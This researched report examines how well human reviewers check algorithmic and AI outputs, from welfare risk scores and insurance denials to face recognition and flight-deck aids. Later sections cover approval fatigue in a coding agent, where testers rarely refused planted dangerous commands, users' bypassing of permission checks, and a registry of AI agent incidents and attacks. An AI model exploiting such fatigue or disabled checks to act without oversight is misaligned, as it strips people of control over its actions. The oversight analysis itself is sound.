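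The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in the middle. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score matched their decision, they noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. When a score did not match, the caseworkers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some reasons were good, such as that the tool did not use information about the current allegation. Others rested on a misunderstanding. One caseworker attributed a low score to a parent's single drink-driving charge, although the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

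A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but a score of 16 led them to take the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse involving a child whose family already had an open case. Across the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between score and decision, although a sample of this size could miss a modest one.

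These caseworkers did not automatically accept the advice, but they examined it only when they disliked it, so they would have missed a wrong score that supported a wrong decision. They also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed since.

The Douglas scores may have had so little visible effect because teams were supposed to reach an assessment before looking at them. In Grimon and Mills's trial, someone read out the score after the allegation but before the team deliberated. Giving the score last protects the team's own judgement, but it also makes the score easier to explain away. No one has randomly varied the order in these meetings, so this explanation remains a guess.

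### Spain's ratings of women at risk

VioGén, a system run by Spain's interior ministry, rates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The rating helps police decide how much protection to give the woman. Officers are trained to overrule it when the evidence contradicts it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure from a report by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. That report relied on limited data, and the two figures may come from the same source.

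A rating that is too low can have fatal consequences. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and VioGén had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk, according to New York Times findings carried by The Star.

The ratings could still have been useful despite those deaths, because most of the women assessed are in the lower groups. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* puts only 3% of women at medium risk or above, the level at which it says effective police protection begins. It also says that one woman in seven received protection in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the 3%. If the 98 killings are typical, a woman rated medium or above was about 25 times as likely to be killed as one rated lower using the 3% figure, or nearly five times as likely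 if the share was one in seven. Either way, the system identified many of the women in the greatest danger, and police protection may have saved others.

An acceptance rate of 95% can't show whether officers examined the ratings. It would help to know how many of the 55 women's files contained evidence of serious danger when the officer accepted the rating. Reviewers who know a woman died tend to find warning signs, so a fair review would mix these files with those of women who had the same rating and survived, and hide the outcomes.

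Outsiders have not been able to do this. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Eticas offered in 2018 to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not approve it. Eticas instead worked from public records and interviews with survivors.

Judges can also use the ratings, which weakens what should be a separate check, because a mistake that the police have accepted can then get past the judge too. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to forbid her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both girls. The judge had other reasons too, so a higher rating might not have changed the ruling.

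### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by adding up points for their answers to 24 questions. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) explains the scoring, which the ministry had kept secret until a court ordered its release. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third profile, for people with supposedly poor job prospects. This group, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most training and job schemes.

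Counsellors were allowed to change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a ministry figure reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. They had to type a justification each time, and the screen warned them that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that counsellors mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

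Counsellors were under severe time pressure. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. There were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor that year.

Agreement probably doesn't explain why counsellors left the other 99.42% of profiles unchanged. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A tool can be useless without being wrong in every case, but offices with such a low opinion of it would presumably have overridden it more often if that had been easy.

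The 0.58% also understates the counsellors' influence on the results. They filled in 16 of the 24 answers, choosing from lists that the unemployed person never saw. Homelessness was not among the listed obstacles to work, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" when the problem was the lack of an address. Small choices like this could change a person's profile. Someone with 57 points stayed in the second profile, but four more points for having registered mainly to get health insurance would have moved them to the third. Some counsellors made sure homeless people were put in the third profile regardless of their points.

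The acceptance rate of 99.42% therefore misses decisions that people made before the software produced a result, which means the computer did not decide all of those cases alone. But a counsellor who picked answers to get a particular profile was not reviewing the tool's result, and did not reliably help the client. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in many areas, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, also concludes that oversight depended on policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology, as well as on how people think.

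In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court found that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish the tool.

### Insurance denials

For some decisions, the time a reviewer takes is more informative than the acceptance rate. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment the doctor billed, and flags combinations Cigna does not accept. A Cigna doctor then has to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

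The doctors could have reviewed only a small share of the claims carefully, even if the average hides some careful reviews among many careless ones. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time on proper five-minute reviews, they would have covered 1,200 claims, or one in 250. The review rate was therefore at most 0.4%, and by the formula for the catch rate, the doctors stopped at most 0.4% of the wrong denials. Even one-minute reviews would have covered only one claim in 50.

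Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that PxDx sped up payment and used simple code matching rather than AI, and that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna may be right that the matching is simple and mostly accurate, since a denial can be correct without review. But a doctor who has not opened the file cannot tell whether anything in it would justify an exception.

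The dispute is less clear-cut over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it for people in private Medicare plans. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, giving one patient extra days would have meant shortening another patient's stay.

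UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and that physicians decided coverage using Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could be true, because a physician may sign every denial while the staff who prepare the cases are under pressure to match the algorithm. The question would then be whether the physician's signature amounts to a decision. The EU's highest court faced a similar question about credit scores.

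Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They claim that patients win more than nine in ten appeals against these denials. If so, many of the challenged denials were wrong. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this would not be the error rate for all denials. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

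### Face-recognition matches treated as proof

Police who use face recognition often have more time than a Cigna doctor and more freedom than a naviHealth employee. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns similar faces. Police forces commonly call the result an investigative lead, which means officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches he had not stolen, after facial recognition software matched his photograph to the shop's video. The report on the match warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a photo line-up to a security consultant, who picked Williams although she had seen only the video and had not witnessed the theft. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and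 carjacking after another match, and the victim had also picked her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

A line-up is a weak check on a face match. The software has already searched its database for the face most like the suspect's, so a witness who compares six photographs with a memory or a video is likely to choose the same one. The witness is judging resemblance again, so the choice isn't separate evidence. A phone record, an alibi or a look at Woodruff herself would be independent evidence. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed not to arrest anyone because of a face match alone, or a line-up based on one.

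The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police were known to have wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after face-recognition matches. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The practice was therefore not confined to Detroit, but these figures don't show how common it was. Officers may have dropped thousands of false leads after a quick check, and a list of wrongful arrests would not include those leads.

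### What the cases have in common

The child-welfare workers departed from their scores most freely, and they also had the best conditions for doing so.

| Case | Time per case | Information besides the output | Authority to disagree | Penalty or cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Unknown | The call and the family's records | Yes | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
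| Colorado child-protection teams | About 12 minutes in Douglas County | The report, the family's history and colleagues' views | Yes | None formally, though one team worried about a supervisor |
| VioGén | Unknown | The woman's account and police evidence | Yes | Unknown |
| Polish job centres | About 5 minutes | The interview | Yes | A written reason, and fear of supervisors |
| PxDx | 1.2 seconds | The patient's file, if anyone opened it | Yes, for the doctor | Unknown |
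| nH Predict | Unknown | The patient's medical records | Disputed | Discipline for missing targets, according to STAT |
| Face recognition | Often days | Alibis, phone records and the suspect's appearance | Yes | None known |

Nearly everyone had formal authority to disagree, so it explains little of the differences. The time available and the effort of disagreeing fit them better. Polish counsellors had to justify any change within a five-minute interview, while accepting the result took no effort. But needing a supervisor's approval doesn't always stop people from disagreeing. Allegheny workers needed it, and they still closed a third of the calls with the mandatory label.

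The face-recognition arrests are the exception, because the officers had time, authority and accessible evidence but did not use the evidence. These conditions may be necessary for review but not sufficient. The seven cases differ in country, task and period, so comparing them cannot separate the causes. Researchers and journalists also chose them for different reasons. Academic researchers studied the child-welfare tools with the agencies' cooperation, while the reporting on PxDx and the wrongful arrests concentrated on failures.

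### An audit for a single office

An office that uses risk scores could deliberately repeat the Allegheny comparison by tracking how often staff investigate cases at each combination of displayed score and correct score. If staff only follow the screen, the share they investigate depends only on the displayed score. If they also use the rest of the file, then among cases with the same displayed score, they investigate a larger share of those with higher correct scores. In Allegheny, for displayed scores between 11 and 15, the share investigated rose from about 30% to almost 60% when the correct score was higher than the displayed one.

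The safest way to run this audit is to use past errors. Scoring systems often use data that someone later corrects, so an office that stores every displayed score can recalculate it with the corrected data and look for mismatches. Reliably detecting a difference as large as 30% versus 60% would take only about 40 cases in each group. Detecting the smaller difference in how Allegheny workers treated the mandatory label, 57% versus 66%, would take about 460 in each. If there are too few natural errors, the office can put altered scores on copies of closed cases and give them to staff as an exercise. It should not alter scores on live cases, where a false low score could leave a child with a violent parent.

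The comparison measures whether staff use other evidence, but not how well they use it. To measure that, outside experts would have to read a random sample of files, without seeing the score or the decision, and record what they would have decided. If staff depart from the score but their decisions match the experts' no more often than the score does, they are overriding it at random.

An insurer can record whether the doctor opened the patient's file before signing a denial, and how long it stayed open. If the doctor never opened it, the denial went out without review. If the doctor did open it, independent doctors would need to re-examine a random sample of such denials, including those that nobody appealed. For face recognition, a police force would have to record every match, what officers did to test it and whether they dropped it. Auditors could then count the false leads that officers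 caught.

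## Why reviewers stop checking, and what makes them check more

As in the face-recognition arrests, people who are able to check do not always do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (which a tired overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. An organisation can grant the power and supply the information once, but attention and motivation can run down within a shift, and skill may fade over months.

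### Watching the aid instead of the instruments

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They steered with a joystick and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to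 press. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown the error each time. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) said the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits.

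Yet the participants with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They handled about 11 more routine events correctly but made about six errors that the other group hardly ever made. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much harm those six errors do. A participant who followed all of the aid's advice and did nothing else would have scored 88.

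These participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on such errors and gave attention the central role in explaining them. People monitor a system less well when other manual tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here. The problem affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

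Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it every time | 3.31 |
| The same order, plus teaching about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

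The teaching reliably cut commission errors, by about a third, but did not reduce omission errors. The order to check and the word "Verify" had no measurable effect on either.

The students did no better in pairs than alone. On average, they followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If a pilot and a co-pilot had checked independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, the pair would have followed only about 29%. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them, but a second lawyer who signs a brief usually has other work too.

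Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that words like "over-reliance" can misdescribe the cause of these errors and so lead to the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures address only some of the causes. In the flight task, for example, the aid announced 94 of the 100 events, so when it was silent, there was usually nothing to do. A student who concentrated on the joystick in the meantime was dividing attention sensibly, and removing the joystick task would help more than telling the student to be less complacent.

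### Warnings and explanations

A warning about a particular case may work better than a general reminder. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a case-specific warning on 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a serious error into three of the six recommendations.

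One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light for each case. The average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation set the colour. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green meant all three ratings were at full confidence.

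Qazi and colleagues found that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's first trial, faulty advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so a gain of this size would be worth having, although the true gain could be very small. The score combines several things, including the list of possible diagnoses and the proposed next steps, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors. The same physicians saw both the lights and the accuracy figure, so the trial also can't separate their effects.

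The lights work only if the three rating models detect the error. The researchers planted the errors in this study, and those should be fairly easy to detect for a model that can answer the question correctly. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the raters may be more likely to make the same mistake, particularly since one of them, GPT-5.1, is from the same family as the adviser.

Unreliable red and green lights on AI recommendations could lead physicians to catch fewer errors. Suppose physicians catch 50% of wrong recommendations without lights, 80% of those marked red and 30% of those marked green. If 70% of the wrong recommendations get a red light, physicians catch 65% overall. If only 20% do, they catch 40%, because most of the errors are marked green and physicians check those less carefully.

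Explanations are a more popular remedy, but Vaccaro and colleagues' two analyses did not establish that they help. A likely problem is that the explanation usually comes from the same system that produced the answer. It can show a radiologist which part of a scan to check again, but a reader who only asks whether it sounds convincing has spent extra time and still has nothing independent to compare the answer with.

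### Too many requests

Developers who use AI agents face an extreme version of the volume problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each command it runs, which can mean hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, which avoided the usual risk of planting errors.

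Each tester met one planted dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue, though the figures compare different people, not the same people over time.

Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, because it published the experiment while making an automated check the default in place of these approvals. It reports that the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier people to begin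 with. Sampling error is a smaller concern, because with so many testers the 13.6% is accurate to within about two points.

In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's single requests for approval but 39% of its plans. Plans arrive less often and cover more work, so people may think about them more carefully. But developers can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch errors in plans. Reviewing a plan also doesn't protect against a dangerous command that was not in it.

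Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed the permission system or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off. Too many requests can lead users to change the settings, which raises the system's formal autonomy as well as its effective autonomy.

Limiting caseloads can give reviewers more breaks or more time for each decision. Breaks alone would not have helped Anthropic's testers much. Even if every session had ended before fatigue set in, they would have caught about one dangerous command in six. More time for each decision is expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials they signed in two months, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months. An insurer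 facing that cost might issue fewer automatic denials, or drop the doctor's signature if the law allowed it.

Reviewers can save effort by checking fewer items more carefully. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade too generously. These were design workshops that recorded people's experiences, so they cannot establish which approach catches the most errors. Selective checking also requires some knowledge of where the system tends to fail, which reviewers won't have when they or the system are new.

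People can also look for patterns across many decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned. An insurer, for example, could identify the kinds of denial that patients most often overturn on appeal and suspend those denials. This needs far fewer staff than reading every file, but it comes too late for the first patients and misses errors that occur only once.

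### When errors become rare

A better system gives its reviewers less reason to check. A reviewer gains from checking an output only if

error rate × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to look up a citation from an AI tool, which is worth $25 at $300 an hour. Missing an invented citation carries a 50% chance of a $5,000 fine, so it costs the lawyer $2,500 on average. The lawyer recognises 80% of invented citations when checking. If 2% of citations are invented, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,500 = $40, so it is worth doing. If the tool improves until only 0.2% are invented, each check saves $4 and still costs $25. A lawyer who counts only their own losses should stop checking when fewer than 1.25% of citations are invented.

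Real lawyers don't do this calculation, and few know how often their tools are wrong. The calculation shows whether they have an incentive to check more or less. It can also show how the errors that get through would change if most people responded by checking less and the review rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

| | Original system | Half as many errors | A tenth as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
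| Review rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detection rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Catch rate | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wrong outputs that pass, as a share of all outputs | 0.56% | 0.92% | 0.184% |

At these review rates, a tenfold cut in the system's errors reduces the errors that pass review only threefold. If the system makes half as many errors, more get through than before. Its errors have to fall by a factor of about 3.3 just to leave people as safe as they were.

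Reviewers are sometimes right to stop checking, because if a check costs more than the harm it prevents, their time is better spent on something else. But the reviewer's own loss from an error is often much smaller than the total. Suppose an invented citation costs the lawyer, the client and the court $20,000 between them. At an error rate of 0.2%, each check prevents an average of $32 of harm and is still worth its $25 cost, even though it saves the lawyer only $4. An insurer's doctor may lose nothing from a wrongful denial.

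Planted errors can close this gap if catching or missing them has consequences for the reviewer. At a real error rate of 0.2%, checking each citation costs the lawyer $21 more than the expected benefit. A firm could replace another 2% of citations with invented ones, then reward the lawyer for catching them or penalize the lawyer for missing them. Catching one would have to be worth about $1,300 to the lawyer to make checking worthwhile again.

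Planting fake citations to keep reviewers checking is an expensive way to catch a few real errors. A set of 10,000 citations would include 20 invented by the AI and 200 planted ones. Raising the review rate from 0.1 back to 0.9 would take another $200,000 of lawyers' time and catch about 13 more of the AI's inventions, at nearly $16,000 each, before any bonuses. This may be barely worthwhile for citations, but it could be cheap for drug doses.

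Planted errors may also fail if reviewers learn to recognise them, or become so suspicious that they reject more correct outputs. The experiments described so far used planted errors to measure reviewers over a session or two. They did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps the same people alert for months.

### Losing the skill to check

Doctors performing a colonoscopy can use software that marks suspected growths on the live video. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after it came into routine use, by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence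 interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after statistical adjustment.

Sánchez calls this an early signal. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, the periods were short, and all the centres were in one country. The season or the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The mix may well have changed, because the patients examined without the software once it was available might not have been typical. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution.

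If the drop is real, it was very quick for such experienced doctors. They may have picked up a habit of waiting for the software's marks rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and a habit should be easier to reverse. The study is indirect evidence about the catch rate because it tested doctors with the software off, whereas a reviewer of AI advice has to notice what the software misses while it is on.

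The software also helps while it is running. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. If a hospital gained those 12.5 points with the software on and lost the 6 points from the Polish study with it off, it would find adenomas in more patients than it did before adopting the software, as long as it used the software in more than about a third of colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide because the two studies had very different patients. Finding more adenomas also does not necessarily prevent more cancers.

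Regular practice without AI might preserve the skill, but doctors would miss more adenomas during that practice. At the Danish rates, switching the software off for one colonoscopy in ten would leave about 12 in every 1,000 patients with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with the software on. Doctors could practise on recorded videos instead, though that takes time away from patients.

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. This gives them practice on every case and stops the system's answer from shaping their own. It also produces a record of what they thought, which auditors can use.

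People who decide before seeing the advice may catch more of the system's errors without making better final decisions. In the earlier example, the system was wrong in 10% of cases and the person in 20%, and their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose that people who see the advice first keep their own answer in 30% of the disagreements where they are right and 10% of those where they are wrong. People who have already written down an answer are more attached to it, and might keep it in 70% and 30% of those cases, respectively.

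| | Advice first | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the system's errors that the person corrects | 24% | 56% |
| Final error rate | 9.4% | 9.8% |

The person who decides first corrects more than twice as many of the system's errors, but adds so many new ones that the final error rate is slightly higher. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid rare disasters might still prefer to have people decide first, provided the errors they add are less serious than those they remove. The risk is that people also stop listening to good advice, as may have happened in Douglas County's child-protection teams.

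Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also uses up most of the time the system was meant to save. It works better for diagnoses and risk ratings than for drafts. A lawyer can't write a brief just to check the AI's version, but they could first list the cases they expect to find in it.

### Having to justify only disagreement

Polish counsellors had to write a reason for changing an unemployed person's profile, but not for accepting it. Correcting a wrong profile therefore took the counsellor time and perhaps caused them trouble, while the benefit went to the unemployed person. Such a rule gives even a counsellor with perfect judgement a reason to accept a wrong profile. Insurers that discipline staff for missing an algorithm's targets create the same incentive more directly.

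Organisations have a fair reason to ask people to justify overriding AI advice, because overrides can also be wrong and a written reason lets someone examine them. Dropping the requirement might increase bad overrides along with good ones.

An organisation could require reasons for accepting the AI's output as well as for changing it. In Poland, where counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, they would have had to write about 170 times as many reasons. Asking for a reason in a random 5% of acceptances would have required about nine times as many. The request would have to come after the person had accepted the output, because otherwise they could check only the cases they knew they had to explain.

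Reviewers can meet a requirement to give a written reason without checking anything, by pasting the same sentence each time or asking a chatbot to write it. This is harder if the form asks for one fact from the file that does not appear in the AI's output. A supervisor can verify the answer in seconds, but a correct answer proves only that the reviewer opened the file.

Greater personal liability also gives reviewers a reason to check, but it doesn't give them more time to do so. If Cigna's doctors were threatened with fines, they would need fewer claims to review before they could check them, or they would refuse to sign.

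### Making the check cheaper

Automatic citation checkers reduce the time lawyers spend checking by searching a legal database for each cited case and comparing the quotations with the text. If checking a citation this way takes six seconds of the lawyer's time, worth 50 cents, then in the earlier example checking is worthwhile as long as more than one citation in 4,000 is invented, instead of one in 80. People may therefore keep doing a quick check even after the AI tool has improved enough that they would abandon a slow one. The checker has to use a real database, because asking the chatbot whether its own cases exist, as Schwartz did, is just as quick but gives little assurance that they do.

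Such a checker cannot determine whether a real case supports the argument. In the proportions LawDistrict recorded, 26 of every 100 errors are misdescriptions of real cases, and the other 74 are invented cases or false quotations. Suppose a lawyer who reads every case catches 60% of each kind. About 40 errors would pass, including about 10 misdescriptions. A checker that finds 95% of the invented cases and false quotations would let only about four through, but if the lawyer trusts it and stops reading, all 26 misdescriptions would pass too. The total would fall from about 40 to 30, while the number of misdescribed cases reaching the judge would rise from about 10 to 26. An opponent or a judge would have to read the cases to find them.

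The checker's other weakness is false alarms, which occur because no database contains every decision. If 1% of real citations are missing from the database and 0.2% of all citations are invented, the checker will flag two invented citations and about ten real ones in every 1,000, so five in six alarms will be false. Lawyers who find that most alarms are false may begin to dismiss them, as Schwartz dismissed his failed search for *Varghese*.

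A court could prevent this by making the check mandatory. Its electronic filing system could hold back any brief with a flagged citation until the lawyer supplied a copy of the decision and said where it came from. A clerk could then confirm the decision with the court that had supposedly issued it. In this example, these extra checks would be needed for 12 in every 1,000 citations.

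## Does the severity of incidents follow formal autonomy?

When an organisation removes a human check, more of the system's errors take effect. With a catch rate of c, a share 1 − c of the wrong outputs already gets past the check. Without it they all take effect, so removing the check multiplies the errors that take effect by

1/(1 − c)

| Who checks | Catch rate (c) | Removing the check multiplies errors by |
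|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers facing a dangerous command | 0.136 | 1.16 |
| Kenyan clinical officers, on the strict count | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| The careful office in the earlier example | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| A profession that catches 99% of errors | 0.99 | 100 |

Dropping a check can be disastrous if the check is very good, but it changes little if the check is weak. The formula assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct outputs. If they do, removing them also removes those errors, and the total number of errors can fall.

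### More failures or worse ones

The barrier view predicts that systems needing approval do less harm than those acting alone. But the factor 1/(1 − c) applies to the number of failures, and the average harm per failure changes only if reviewers catch the worst errors more or less often than other errors.

Let h be the share of all potential harm that reviewers prevent. Removing the check multiplies total harm by 1/(1 − h) and the average harm per failure by (1 − c)/(1 − h). In the earlier example, reviewers caught 72% of 200 errors, of which 190 would each have done one unit of harm and ten would each have done a hundred.

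| | All ten grave errors caught | Grave errors caught as often as others | Two of ten grave errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm per failure, with the check | 1 | 5.95 | 15.1 |
| Average harm per failure, without it | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Removing the check multiplies failures by | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Removing the check multiplies total harm by | 21 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In the last column, removing the check lowers the average severity of failures even though total harm rises by 40%, because the minor errors that reviewers used to catch now get through. Incidents could therefore be more severe on average in advisory systems than in autonomous ones, even when human checks are preventing harm.

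Nobody knows which column is closest to real workplaces. In Biro's simulation, physicians caught the draft that overlooked a child's diabetic ketoacidosis less often than faulty drafts overall. This suggests that the last column is closest, but the evidence comes from a single error.

One fault may also produce thousands of wrong outputs before anyone notices, and a database may record them all as one incident. Requiring approval slows the errors even if reviewers catch none, as in the earlier example of clerks signing refusals. Formal autonomy can therefore make an incident larger without making any single wrong output worse. Quick approvals like those of Cigna's doctors do little to slow the errors.

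### What the incident collections contain

The largest collection discussed here has autonomy labels, but no published result shows whether severity follows autonomy. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred. They could compare 1,901 of the incidents with company filings from before and after the event. They report results for these incidents by type of risk, by who suffered and by company, but not by level of autonomy or by severity.

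The released data include the type of harm and distinguish deaths and injuries from financial or reputational damage, so someone could count the deaths at each level of autonomy. This count would be better with all 9,001 incidents, because the 1,901 matched ones are an unusual selection. Each had to involve a company that files with the American securities regulator, and five companies account for 76% of them. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones.

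*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing incidents by autonomy. It collects 487 public reports, mostly about AI agents, and records whether each event harmed someone or only showed that harm was possible. The raw shares below cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, while the standardised shares cover the whole registry.

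| Autonomy shown in the event | Records with realised harm | Raw share | Standardised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 8% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 54% | 45% |

Most of the gradient in the raw shares disappears in the standardised figures, which estimate what each share would be if every level had the same mix of research reports and real events as the whole registry. The raw shares seem to support the barrier view, but that mix differs between levels. Security researchers who reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, usually without hurting anyone, supplied 76 of the 83 records for assistants and only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems.

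Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about autonomy from either set of figures. One reason is that the approval-gated group in the 336-record subset has only two records from real use rather than research, and both involved harm. Applying the registry's overall mix to this subset also gives 41%, but the result would have been 19% if one of those two events, an attack by an outsider, had ended harmlessly.

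Realised harm also doesn't measure severity, because each event counts once, whether it affected one person or thousands. Kumar and colleagues tried to record financial loss and whether the damage was reversible, but too few sources included this information for them to use it.

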